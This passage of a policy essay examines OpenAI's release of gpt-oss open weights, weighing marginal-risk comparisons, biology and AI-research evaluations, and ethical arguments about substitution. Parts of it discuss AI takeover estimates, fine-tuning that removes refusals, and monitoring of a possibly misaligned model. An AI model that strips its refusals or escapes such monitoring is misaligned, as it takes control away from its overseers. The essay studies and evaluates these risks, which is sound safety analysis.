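Few AI researchers meet this standard when they make similar claims. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model, which uses less memory, performs about as well as the original. None came with a numerical margin stated in advance. Singh concluded that the published evidence could not establish the claims, not that they were false.

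Singh also found that models with almost the same score often get different questions right. Two compressed versions of one model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics questions, yet about 9% of the answers changed from right to wrong between them and nearly as many changed from wrong to right. A candidate that ties with every rival may therefore still solve problems that none of them can. Some of these differences are due to chance, which a developer could check for by repeatedly asking the questions that only the candidate got right.

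A developer that doesn't want to commit to a margin could instead report the smallest one its data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, takes this approach. In the example above, the smallest margin would be about 14 points. Readers could then judge whether a possible lead of that size is acceptable. The drawback is that the developer can make the same judgment after seeing the result, when it has already planned a release.

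Setting the margin in advance helps only if others can check it. When METR asked how OpenAI decided that a model had reached High capability, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. OpenAI also published no margin for the comparison with other open models.

Even a test with enough questions can fail to detect real differences. The European Medicines Agency calls the ability to detect them assay sensitivity, and warns that without it two treatments look more alike than they are. OpenAI's cyber ranges lacked this sensitivity. Drug trials can check for it by including a placebo group and seeing whether they distinguish the established drug from the placebo. OpenAI's o3 served a somewhat similar purpose in the biology tests. It scored higher than the fine-tuned gpt-oss on three of the four, so the tests did separate at least some strong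 models. But this doesn't show that they could detect a lead of a few points.

Several hundred expert-written biology questions would be expensive, and a developer might reasonably decide it can't wait for them. It could instead combine results from several tests, as Wallace and colleagues did when they reported an average across SecureBio's four. Passing would not settle whether to release the weights. The European Medicines Agency says the same of drug trials, where regulators still weigh all the evidence on benefits and risks. But a developer using this method would at least have to say how large an advance its tests could have missed.

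### What the scores leave out

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had judged marginal risk by evaluation scores alone. They said that ease of fine-tuning, ease of running the model and the rate of false statements might also matter.

Hardware is the clearest case. gpt-oss-120b fits on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor, partly because OpenAI stores most of its parameters at about 4.25 bits each. The baseline models are larger, and the table shows roughly how much memory they would need if compressed to the same degree, assuming OpenAI tested the largest version of Qwen 3 Thinking.

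| Model | Total parameters | Memory for the weights | 80 GB processors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 65 GB | 1 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 235 billion | 125 GB | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 671 billion | 356 GB | 5 |
| Kimi K2 | About 1 trillion | 531 GB | 7 |

These figures are lower limits, since running a model takes memory beyond the weights themselves. Compression might also reduce the larger models' abilities.

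The comparative test could account for hardware by defining a separate frontier for each level of hardware. Let F(h) be the capability of the best open model that runs on hardware h. A candidate could equal the overall frontier, F, while being well ahead of F(h) for a single processor. OpenAI did not make this comparison or establish whether gpt-oss-20b was an advance among models that run on an ordinary computer. On some general tests, gpt-oss-20b was not far behind the larger gpt-oss-120b. It scored 71.5% without tools on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, against 80.1% for the larger model.

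How much the hardware matters depends on the attacker. Renting eight processors at $2 an hour each costs $16 an hour, which would not stop the well-funded attacker that Wallace and colleagues assumed. The need for this hardware might discourage a novice with little money, or someone who wants to use a private machine to avoid leaving records with a cloud company. Smaller models are also usually cheaper to fine-tune, but the cost may not be much of an obstacle for larger ones. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

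Frequent errors could make gpt-oss less useful to an attacker than its scores suggest. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b answered 17% correctly and 78% incorrectly without browsing. OpenAI's o4-mini did slightly better, with 23% correct and 75% incorrect. The model card gives no such figures for Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Thinking or R1-0528, so it is unclear whether gpt-oss was more or less reliable than these open models. A difference in reliability could matter a good deal to a novice, who may follow a confidently stated error that an expert would recognise.

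## Is it a good reason that similar models are already available?

Suppose OpenAI's comparison was right, and anyone who wanted help with a biological weapon could already download a model about as good as gpt-oss. It still takes an argument to get from there to releasing the weights. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A hostile user can already download a model about as capable as the new one.
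2. If so, releasing the new model adds little harm.
3. Releasing it brings benefits, which outweigh whatever harm it adds.
4. A developer may release a model when the benefits of the release outweigh the harm it adds.
5. So the developer may release this one.

Better tests can settle whether an equal model exists. They can't settle the rest.

### Does a second model add little harm?

If someone who has decided to misuse a model already has one that works, an equally good model gives them nothing new, and withholding it deprives legitimate users without protecting anybody. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning where the capabilities are already cheap and accessible. Zvi Mowshowitz also accepts it in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025), an issue of his AI newsletter. He thought it reasonable to say that once another developer has made the situation dangerous, matching that developer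 doesn't make it much worse.

Many AI companies reason this way about closed models too. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks consider risk relative to competitors' models. A company might weaken its safeguards because a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. Releasing weights has much the same effect as removing most safeguards, so the conditions that Williams and colleagues set out also apply here. For the risk of misuse to stay the same, attackers must know about the rival model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues considered the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

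A new model that is no more capable than existing ones can still add risk if more people know about it. Suppose 100 people want to carry out an attack, and 60 of them would use an existing open model that raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%. That model adds 1.2 successful attacks in expectation. A famous company then releases an equally capable model, and 10 of the other 40 people use it because they have heard of it or find it easier to set up. The second model adds 0.2 successful attacks in expectation, a sixth as many as the first.

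gpt-oss plausibly did attract some users in this way. OpenAI is better known than its Chinese rivals, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called gpt-oss "the best and most usable open model in the world". OpenAI also published a guide to fine-tuning it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that hundreds of versions with the refusals removed appeared after the release. But they also count thousands of such versions of open models in general, so attackers had plenty of alternatives.

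People who can't get one open model can probably switch to another without much difficulty. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) questions the assumption that countries cut off from American weapons would quickly buy elsewhere, but switching to a different open model usually takes only a download and some setup. Anyone determined enough to build a biological weapon would probably find the alternatives, so the extra users gained by releasing a new model are likely to be mostly less determined people, who are also less likely to succeed.

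Licences affect attackers only indirectly, since a terrorist will ignore them. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, which imposes almost no restrictions. Willison (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, its 2026 successor to Kimi K2, requires some large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement before using the model commercially. A more permissive licence encourages companies to host a model and build tools for it, and some of those tools will help attackers too.

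The condition about using both models is harder to dismiss. gpt-oss beat the other open models on TroubleshootingBench, so an attacker who already had another model for planning might have added gpt-oss for laboratory problems. A comparison at release also can't establish how much harm the model could cause later, because users go on modifying it, as Tse and colleagues point out. If users put most of their work into the newer model, it could become more capable than models that matched it at release.

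The argument is weaker still for harms that nobody intends, because a second model can add to the risk from the first instead of replacing it. Bad medical advice, for example, harms more people as more people use unreliable models, even if an equally unreliable model already exists. Williams and colleagues also consider the risk that developers lose control of a model. If each of two models independently carries a 1% chance of this, the chance that it happens with at least one is almost 2%.

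### Could the existing model still disappear?

This argument also assumes that the existing model will stay available. If its developer could still take it down before many people had copied it, releasing a similar model might make those capabilities permanently available. If q is the chance that hostile users can still get the first model, the probability that the second release changes whether they can get such a model is 1 − q, which is 1% if q is 0.99 and 30% if q is 0.7.

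q is probably close to 1 soon after a release. Moonshot had promised K3's weights by 27 July 2026, and by late that day Willison had found seven providers offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models.

The objection therefore matters mainly when the baseline model is only a few hours or days old, or when its developer has announced the weights but not yet published them. A developer deciding whether to release its own model could address the objection by waiting a few weeks before counting a new rival as part of the open-weight frontier, which would be a small burden.

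### Do the benefits survive the same comparison?

Open-weight models are useful. In its 2024 comment to the US government, OpenAI listed academic research on model internals, running models on local devices, and modifying them for particular purposes. Altman emphasised privacy and people's control over their own AI when he announced gpt-oss. Scott Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), argues that only open weights let an AI truly belong to its user, because otherwise a company decides what the user may do with it. Even Anthropic, which did not sign an industry letter supporting open weights, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" in a July 2026 statement.

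However, most of these benefits come from having *some* good open model, so users already have them if an equal one is available. A developer can't fairly take Kimi K2 into account when estimating the harm of its release but ignore it when estimating the benefits.

The new model's added benefits and harms come from how it differs from existing ones. gpt-oss needed less hardware than its main rivals, and some organisations would trust an American developer more than a Chinese one. Some of these advantages also help attackers, but probably less than they help legitimate users. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines may care a lot about who trained the model, while a terrorist probably doesn't. So the benefits could well outweigh the added harm, but the case for this depends on differences that the biology tests did not measure.

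Altman also wanted the world to build on open AI "created in the United States, based on democratic values". British politicians have defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia in a similar way. According to Christensen's *The Morality of Substitution Intervention*, they argue that Britain uses the influence it gains from the sales more benignly than another supplier would. This reasoning doesn't transfer well to open weights, because a developer keeps little influence over people who have downloaded its model. The Chinese models also remain available, so while a popular American model might draw legitimate users away from them, it gives attackers an additional option.

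Supporters of open models may object that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to restrict release. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that restrictions require strong evidence, and that uncertain legal standards already put open developers at a disadvantage. This is a stronger argument against a government ban than against a developer's own caution, because a developer that withholds a model for a few months can still release it later.

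### Does "someone else did it" remove responsibility?

Philosophers have examined this kind of reasoning most closely in debates about the arms trade. Politicians sometimes say that selling weapons to an oppressive government is permissible because its victims would be no worse off than without the sale. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument. One of his replies is that the victims often are worse off, because some harms are additive (each further sale makes things worse) rather than substitutive (one supplier's sale replaces another's).

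Christensen is concerned with what he calls expressed harms, as distinct from some of the material damage that weapons do. Expressed harms have no obvious counterpart in a model release, but the distinction between substitutive and additive harm is still useful. An attacker who switches from Kimi K2 to an equally capable gpt-oss does substitutive harm, while an attacker who would not otherwise have used an open model does additive harm.

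A different reply is that a supplier can be responsible even if the victims are no worse off. Christensen argues in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression* that a state that arms an oppressive regime facilitates its crimes and so becomes complicit in them. He rejects the defence that the regime would have got weapons elsewhere. An AI developer is in a somewhat better position than that state, because it does not choose an oppressor as its customer and most of its users have lawful purposes, but it knows that hostile users can download the model.

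Williams and colleagues give an example from the law. A worker has jobs at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill even without its contribution. Some courts would still hold every company liable, because otherwise no company would be responsible for a death they caused together.

The comparative test avoids part of this problem because it counts only models that are already out. The first developer to release a capability can't point to an existing model, so somebody remains responsible for making the capability available. The problem returns if developers may also excuse themselves by predicting that a rival will soon release something similar, because every developer could then do so, including the first. The prediction would often be true. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek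 and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss.

Each new model may also be only slightly more dangerous than the last. In *Against the no-difference argument*, Elga (2023) imagines 1,000 people who each turn up a machine that causes a victim discomfort. Each increase is too small for the victim to notice. Elga argues that it is unsound to conclude that each person acted permissibly on the grounds that each made no difference. His argument applies more to a series of releases than to a single one.

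A defender of release can reply that the developer shouldn't base the decision on blame. If withholding the model would protect nobody, it would keep the developer's conscience clear while depriving legitimate users of the model. I think this is a good reply when the added harm is close to zero, but that harm includes any that comes from influencing other developers. In discussing "it makes no difference" arguments, the philosopher Jonathan Glover considers cases where an apparently pointless act matters because it affects how others behave. The lecture notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) call these spirals. Mowshowitz doubted that this applied to gpt-oss if the other developers were going to release their models whatever OpenAI did.

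### Mowshowitz's condition

Mowshowitz wrote that if OpenAI had to release open weights at all, its combination of an absolute limit and a relative one seemed "the right rule, if getting different answers would have meant not releasing". If OpenAI would have released the weights whatever the answers were, the comparison would describe the release but would not be a reason for it.

There is little public evidence on whether OpenAI met this condition. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for further safety testing, which suggests that the tests could at least affect the timing of the release. Wallace and colleagues did not say what OpenAI would have done if gpt-oss had been well ahead of existing open models. Mowshowitz was unsure whether it was. He thought one of the biology results showed a potentially substantial jump, although other tests showed less of one.

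He approved of the rule but thought OpenAI had made "a huge mistake" with the release, even leaving misuse aside. His main worry was distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's outputs. gpt-oss shows its reasoning in full, and he expected Chinese companies to learn from it and narrow the gap with American ones. A comparison of biology scores would not measure this risk. He acknowledged that it would matter less if the models turned out not to be good enough for anyone to want to copy.

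### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to put numbers on the harm. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)* (2025), he gave three personal estimates:

- The release would cause perhaps 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism in expectation.
- There was about a 25% chance that, in retrospect, gpt-oss would fit OpenAI's description of High capability.
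- The release would still save more lives than it cost over the longer term.

These are rough guesses by one researcher, and they may look inconsistent, but it is possible to hold all three.

The release most likely kills nobody, but the expected death toll is 2,000 because there is a small chance that it contributes to a catastrophe. Greenblatt puts the death toll of COVID-19 at around 30 million, so a 1 in 15,000 chance of causing a pandemic that bad would come to 2,000 expected deaths. His figure already allows for what other developers do. He thought it would be higher if OpenAI were the only one releasing such models, or if all the others were at least as careful.

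The 25% estimate is compatible with OpenAI's conclusion because it means gpt-oss probably did not reach High. Greenblatt complained that the tests couldn't rule out the possibility that it had. He also gave o3 a 35% chance of meeting the same description, which makes it less reassuring that gpt-oss scored below o3. Even a model just below the High threshold could give some help that leads to deaths.

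The claimed net benefit comes from reducing a much larger risk. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), written two months earlier, Greenblatt put the chance of AI systems taking control from humans at roughly 30%. He thought AI takeover and other causes might kill perhaps 20% of people in expectation. Open weights could reduce this risk by letting safety researchers outside the AI companies inspect and modify capable models, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. Twenty percent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion, so on his figures a release that lowered these expected deaths by one part in 800,000 would offset 2,000 deaths.

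This shows why he can accept the harm, but the conclusion is fragile. Nobody can measure an effect of one part in 800,000, and an equally small effect in the other direction would reverse the answer. Greenblatt notes that open weights may help outside researchers make AI more capable in general, which he thinks is probably bad. One commenter on his earlier post objected that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain, but he expected researchers to use somewhat larger models over time. He also thought Redwood would find gpt-oss useful in its own work.

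His view depends less on the availability of similar models than OpenAI's does. He accepted that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models in biology, but he thought the overall level of risk mattered more for avoiding a race to the bottom. In the earlier post, he had argued that releasing even models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons was probably worth it, despite an estimated 100,000 expected deaths a year. He would change his mind once models could greatly speed up AI research.

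He did not think this gave companies permission to go ahead. He wrote that releasing a model with a reasonable chance of being that dangerous would be "a unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate third party made the decision. He tentatively supported releasing gpt-oss but was reluctant to endorse it because of the loss of life.

### A moving target

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI's approach may seem sensible but rests on "a moving target", which OpenAI set within its own framework and without external oversight. The comparison does move, but any measure of added harm has to, because what a hostile user can already download keeps changing. If OpenAI had compared gpt-oss only with the open models of 2023, it would have counted as added harm capabilities that attackers could already get from other developers' newer models. The objection would be stronger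 if OpenAI had relied on the comparison alone, but it also checked gpt-oss against the fixed High threshold.

Özcan and colleagues would prefer shared standards with stricter conditions for more capable models. A developer would have to show that a model at a given level of capability was safe to release under current conditions. This standard could also change, but it would do so when defences improved, such as through better screening of DNA orders, and not merely because a rival had released a dangerous model.

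People can also speak of marginal risk when no equal open model exists. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, wrote about Kimi K3 on X in July 2026, before its weights were out. He said he "might be fine with models presenting this level of marginal risk being open weight", though he was surprised that China was (post reproduced in onusoz, 2026). But Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3* (2026), expected K3 to become the strongest open model, about six months behind the best closed ones, so it might have failed a comparison with existing open models.

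Ball's tolerance seems to rest on the level of danger instead. He thought open models this capable probably made the world "a bit more dangerous", but not enough for people to notice, though at some point they would. That is good enough only if there is a warning before the harm is very large. Alexander expects one, because AI should make terrorists slightly more effective before it makes them vastly more effective, and governments would react to the first small attacks. He concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack while AI helps terrorists only slightly.

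## How was AI research ability treated in the gpt-oss decision?

Greenblatt was willing to accept open releases only until models could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI tracks that ability as "AI self-improvement". Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI examined this category less than the other two in its framework. It ran three tests, without adversarial fine-tuning, and compared the scores with those of its own closed models.

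### What High and Critical mean in this category

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI counted a system's ability to do research that improves its own capabilities as part of AI self-improvement. OpenAI had previously grouped this ability under "Model Autonomy" with the abilities to carry out long tasks without human direction and to survive and copy itself. It gave self-improvement its own category because AI capabilities might accelerate in a way that is hard to track, with severe consequences that are hard to predict.

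A model reaches High if it has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

Critical means fully automated AI research. A model qualifies if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it can produce a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation taking four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

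*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique written after the release of GPT-5.5, argues that the speed criterion would take effect too late. At five times the normal pace, seven months of work would produce about three years of progress before anyone could say that the model had reached Critical. It also objects that OpenAI never defined a generational improvement or "several months". The High threshold is similarly vague, since there is no standard unit for the help a mid-career engineer gives.

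The High definition is also poorly suited to an open-weight model because it concerns OpenAI's own staff, and other users matter too once the weights are public. OpenAI's staff have a lot of computing power and good in-house tools, so a model may affect them quite differently from a university group or a small company.

The definitions seem to have stayed in place since then. The critique still discusses the April 2025 wording, and OpenAI was still classifying models against the High threshold in September 2026. A separate policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, has risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, but none named after self-improvement.

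### Why an open release could not meet the High safeguards

High triggers different safeguards in different categories. The table follows OpenAI's guidelines, and the outside commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* interprets them in much the same way.

| Category | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Yes | Before external deployment | Not listed |
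| Cybersecurity | Yes | For external deployment | For large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

Security controls are meant to stop outsiders or disloyal employees from accessing the model. Those OpenAI lists include strict limits on access, encryption, separated networks, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. OpenAI does not specifically require measures to stop customers from using a High model for AI research.

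The list is probably so short because OpenAI treats High in this category mainly as a warning. Reaching High suggests that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and that OpenAI should already have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical. Under these guidelines, customers could use a High model on OpenAI's servers, but nobody outside the company should obtain the weights. An open release would give everyone the weights that the controls are supposed to protect from theft.

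The framework doesn't directly address an open release in this category, but I think it is fairly safe to infer that a High rating rules one out. OpenAI requires the security controls while it develops a High model, so on a literal reading it could guard the weights until release day and then publish them. But that would defeat the purpose of guarding them, and OpenAI's general rule also requires it to sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before deploying any High model.

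A similar open model would not help justify releasing the weights either. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection, but it must keep them "more protective" than the other developer's. If the other developer had published the weights of a High model, OpenAI could hardly meet that condition while publishing its own.

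A High model that can also work alone for long periods might need a further report on safeguards against misalignment, the risk that the model itself takes harmful actions. Several of the safeguards OpenAI suggests, such as monitoring what the model does and restricting its internet access, depend on whoever is running it, which could be anyone once the weights are public.

### The three evaluations

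OpenAI used one test of general software engineering and two that are closer to AI research.

SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems reported in public software projects. The model receives the code and a description of the problem, and has to fix it without seeing the tests that check its work. Human reviewers had removed tasks with faulty tests or unclear instructions. OpenAI used 477 of the remaining tasks and measured the success rate on a single attempt. It reported that all the models performed similarly, with o4-mini one percentage point ahead of o3.

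OpenAI's general table of results shows how much the scores depend on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks before answering:

| Reasoning effort | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 47.9% | 37.4% |
| Medium | 52.6% | 53.2% |
| High | 62.4% | 60.7% |

Going from low to high effort adds 14.5 points to the larger model's SWE-bench score and 23.3 to the smaller one's. At high effort the two are only 1.7 points apart, which could easily be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 2 points on a test of this size. If SWE-bench is a good guide to this category, the smaller model, which runs on an ordinary computer, offers most of what gpt-oss-120b does.

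The next test used pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) written by OpenAI employees. For each one, OpenAI restored the code to its earlier state and asked the model to make the same change. The model could edit files and run commands, and it succeeded only if its version passed every hidden test for that task. OpenAI describes this as a measure of progress towards automating the job of an OpenAI research engineer. The gpt-oss models scored two percentage points below o4-mini.

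PaperBench tests whether a model can replicate recent AI research from scratch, which involves understanding a paper, writing the code and running the experiments. The full benchmark uses 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning and divides the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. OpenAI used only 10 of the papers, each needing less than 10 gigabytes of outside data, and ran the models at high reasoning effort without browsing.

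PaperBench is less precise than its number of graded tasks suggests. Each paper has more than 400 tasks on average, but a model that misunderstands a paper will probably fail many of them together. With only 10 papers, the choice of papers could change the result a good deal.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not "demonstrate improved performance" on tasks relevant to self-improvement, because o3 and o4-mini remained the best models on all three tests. OpenAI had already judged both models to be below High in every category. High is an absolute threshold, but as in biology, part of OpenAI's case for placing gpt-oss below it was that gpt-oss did no better than these closed models.

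The set-up may have slightly favoured the closed models. On SWE-bench, OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini with internal tools designed for efficient editing and debugging. Such tools are part of a model's scaffolding, the software around it that lets it act and keeps track of its work. Users of gpt-oss can build their own scaffolding, and some of it will probably be better than what was available at release.

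### The tests OpenAI left out

OpenAI did no adversarial fine-tuning for AI research and published no comparison with other open models in this category. Wallace and colleagues explained the lack of fine-tuning in one sentence, writing that self-improvement was "not close to high capability" and that it was "unlikely that incremental fine-tuning would substantially increase these agentic capabilities". Agentic capabilities are those a model needs to carry out a long task by itself, such as planning, using tools and recovering from mistakes.

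This omission is a little hard to reconcile with OpenAI's framework, which calls for testing that matches the access users will have and gives fine-tuning as the example when "the weights will be released". However, OpenAI applies the framework only to deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. If gpt-oss had no such chance in self-improvement, even after fine-tuning, OpenAI could reasonably skip this testing. The omission is therefore defensible if at least one of the two reasons for it is strong enough.

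### Was gpt-oss far from High?

OpenAI's later decisions support the claim that it was. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the three GPT-5.6 models released in July 2026 reached High in self-improvement. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that a considerably stronger model did not reach High either.

| Model | Date | Biological and chemical | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
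|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | High | Critical | Below High |

In its cybersecurity tests, OpenAI had Astra look for unknown flaws in a widely used web browser without expert guidance. Astra found several and built a working attack in 29 hours, then took another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. If a model that can do this is still below High in self-improvement, gpt-oss is unlikely to have been near that level.

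The record could also mean that OpenAI has set the threshold very high, or applies it leniently. OpenAI used five newer tests for Astra, including one made up of 41 real bugs from its own research experiments. Each bug had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, which matches 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI says this is below its indicative threshold for High, and that the model still solves only some of the difficult cases.

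The test included too few bugs to give a precise result. The Wilson interval runs from about 63% to 88%, so Astra's true success rate could be above or below a threshold in the low or middle 80s. A research engineer who could fix three-quarters of such bugs would surely be a useful assistant, although fixing bugs is only part of the job.

The other four tests cover more of that job:

- **KernelGen 1P** asks the model to write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware.
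- **NanoGPT** asks it to shorten the training of a small language model on one H100 chip. The score is the fraction of training time saved, and the best human solution scores 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast.
- **PostTrainBench Lite** asks it to improve an existing open model by further training.
- **MLE-Bench Revised** has 72 machine-learning competition problems.

Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, at training the small language model, but OpenAI rightly points out that this doesn't show Astra could design and carry out a frontier-scale training run. However, a model can meet the definition of High by helping OpenAI's researchers enough, even if it can't do this alone. A set of separate tasks can measure that help only indirectly.

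None of the three tests used for gpt-oss is in the newer set. OpenAI changed its tests partly because models were approaching the maximum score on one of the older ones and another contained problems that no model could solve under the test conditions. Because the two sets share no tests, it is difficult to say how far apart gpt-oss and Astra are.

Outside evidence would help, but there seems to be less of it for self-improvement than for the other categories. According to the critique of OpenAI's red line, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluators.

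Even so, I think OpenAI was very probably right about gpt-oss. For the model to have been at High in August 2025, OpenAI's tests would have to have missed research abilities it had, and OpenAI would also have to have misjudged several much stronger models since. A more lenient reading of the evidence on Astra would not be enough to put gpt-oss at High.

### Would more training have helped?

The claim about fine-tuning has less evidence because OpenAI did not test fine-tuning in this category. The closest experiment is the cybersecurity training by Wallace and colleagues, which required many of the same skills as research engineering. The training barely raised scores, and most of the remaining failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. This suggests that modest extra training doesn't easily fix the weaknesses that limit a model on long tasks.

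In biology, much of the gain from fine-tuning came from removing refusals. An attacker would gain much less this way in AI research, because the model is unlikely to refuse a request to fix a software bug or replicate a paper.

Before release, OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss on problems in coding, mathematics and science, using methods similar to those it used for o3, and had taught it to use tools. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected further training to improve specific abilities without dramatically changing the model's general ability.

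The reasoning behind the gpt-oss decision is weaker on what happens after release. The word "incremental" understates how much further training a released model could receive, since even the attacker simulated in the study had the resources for "substantial additional post-training". The people most likely to improve an open model at AI research are mostly companies and researchers who want better coding assistants. They can work openly, share results and build on one another's improvements, whereas someone training a model to help with biological weapons has to work in secret with far fewer collaborators. A test that simulates one hostile user is therefore a poor guide to how good a released model will become at AI research.

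AI systems may also take over part of this work. In PostTrainBench Lite, an AI agent gets one H100 chip and five hours to improve an open model that has had only its basic training. The agent chooses the data and training method itself. A score of 0 means the model has not improved, and 1 means it has caught up with a reference version that has already had further training. At the $2 an hour used earlier, renting the chip would cost about $10. The open models in this test have 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters, so success with them would not show that an agent could do the same for gpt-oss-120b. But if agents get good at this, improving old open models will take less expertise than Wallace and colleagues assumed.

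OpenAI acknowledges in the Astra system card that further fine-tuning or different scaffolding could bring out more capability than its tests found. It could have checked for this in gpt-oss with little extra work by running the cyber-trained version on the three AI research tests. Unchanged scores would have supported the claim about fine-tuning, while a rise of 10 points would have been a good reason to train a version for AI research as well.

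Even with a gain of that size, gpt-oss would probably still have been well below High. OpenAI's decision about the absolute threshold therefore depends mostly on how far below High the model was, and would hold even if Wallace and colleagues were wrong about fine-tuning.

### What the two reasons leave unanswered

Both reasons are about whether gpt-oss could reach High or, in the combined rule's terms, whether C is below T. They don't address whether gpt-oss was well ahead of other open models at AI research. Suppose High is 60 on an invented scale, the allowed margin is 5 points, and gpt-oss scores 20. It passes the comparison if the best existing open model scores 19 and fails if that model scores 8. OpenAI's published evidence is compatible with either case.

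The comparison with o3 and o4-mini can't fill this gap, and it may even be misleading. On OpenAI's pull requests, gpt-oss came within two points of o4-mini. That is reassuring if the question is whether gpt-oss goes beyond models already judged to be below High. But o4-mini was a strong closed model, so the closer gpt-oss came to it, the more likely gpt-oss was to be ahead of the open models that people could already download.

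OpenAI could defend leaving this question out, since the comparison mainly guards against a mistake in the absolute threshold. In biology, gpt-oss was fairly close to the threshold, so a small mistake could have mattered, but it was probably so far below the self-improvement threshold that even a large mistake would have made no difference. On this view, a big lead over other open models in self-improvement would have been acceptable because all the models were harmless in this respect.

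This is a reasonable argument, but it only works while open models remain far below High. Running the comparison also would not have taken much effort. OpenAI had already set up R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking for the biology tests, and it could have run them on its private pull requests without showing the code to anyone, because it could run open models on its own machines. The result would have given later developers a baseline for AI research, which the gpt-oss assessment did not provide.

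Even that comparison would have covered only the research a model can do itself. Open weights can also speed up AI research because other developers can study them, train them further or use their outputs to train new models. Mowshowitz's worry about distillation was an example. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon does not become part of the weapon, but a released model can be used directly to build the next AI model. It could therefore speed up AI research a lot without scoring well on any of OpenAI's three tests.

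## Could the test be applied to AI research ability today?

OpenAI applied this test only to biology, so anyone applying it to AI research ability has to infer how it would work. The harm is different in kind, and it isn't obvious what to measure. A developer would also need scores for the best current open models, and most of those scores seem to be missing.

### Who would gain from the weights

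The main concern in biology is that a model will help novices, while in AI research it is that whoever has the weights and enough computing power will develop AI faster. The danger is indirect, because someone could build a much more capable model sooner, which would leave less time for safety research and for governments to prepare.

A released model speeds up research only for people with enough compute to run many copies of it and test their ideas in new training runs. Developers who don't use it as a research assistant can still benefit through distillation, by training their own models on its outputs.

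The users who matter most are therefore other AI companies and a few governments and well-funded research groups. One well-equipped laboratory could cause most of the harm, so the number of people who download the model is a poor guide to the danger.

Unlike terrorists, companies mostly obey licences. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, lists the licence conditions on several current open models. Meta's Muse Spark Open has a condition for large hosting businesses similar to Kimi K3's, and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 requires a security review for the very largest companies. These conditions mostly concern revenue, but a developer could in principle write a licence that forbids using its model to build more capable AI. This would be a weak safeguard because the developer might never find out about a violation, and Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of these terms.

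Many AI companies can also pay to use a closed model that is better than any open one. Released weights mainly let them retrain the model, run as many copies as their chips allow, and distil from it without losing their account. Comparing a new model only with open models therefore overstates what its release adds for these companies. The comparison is more accurate for a laboratory that closed developers refuse to serve.

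### Time horizons

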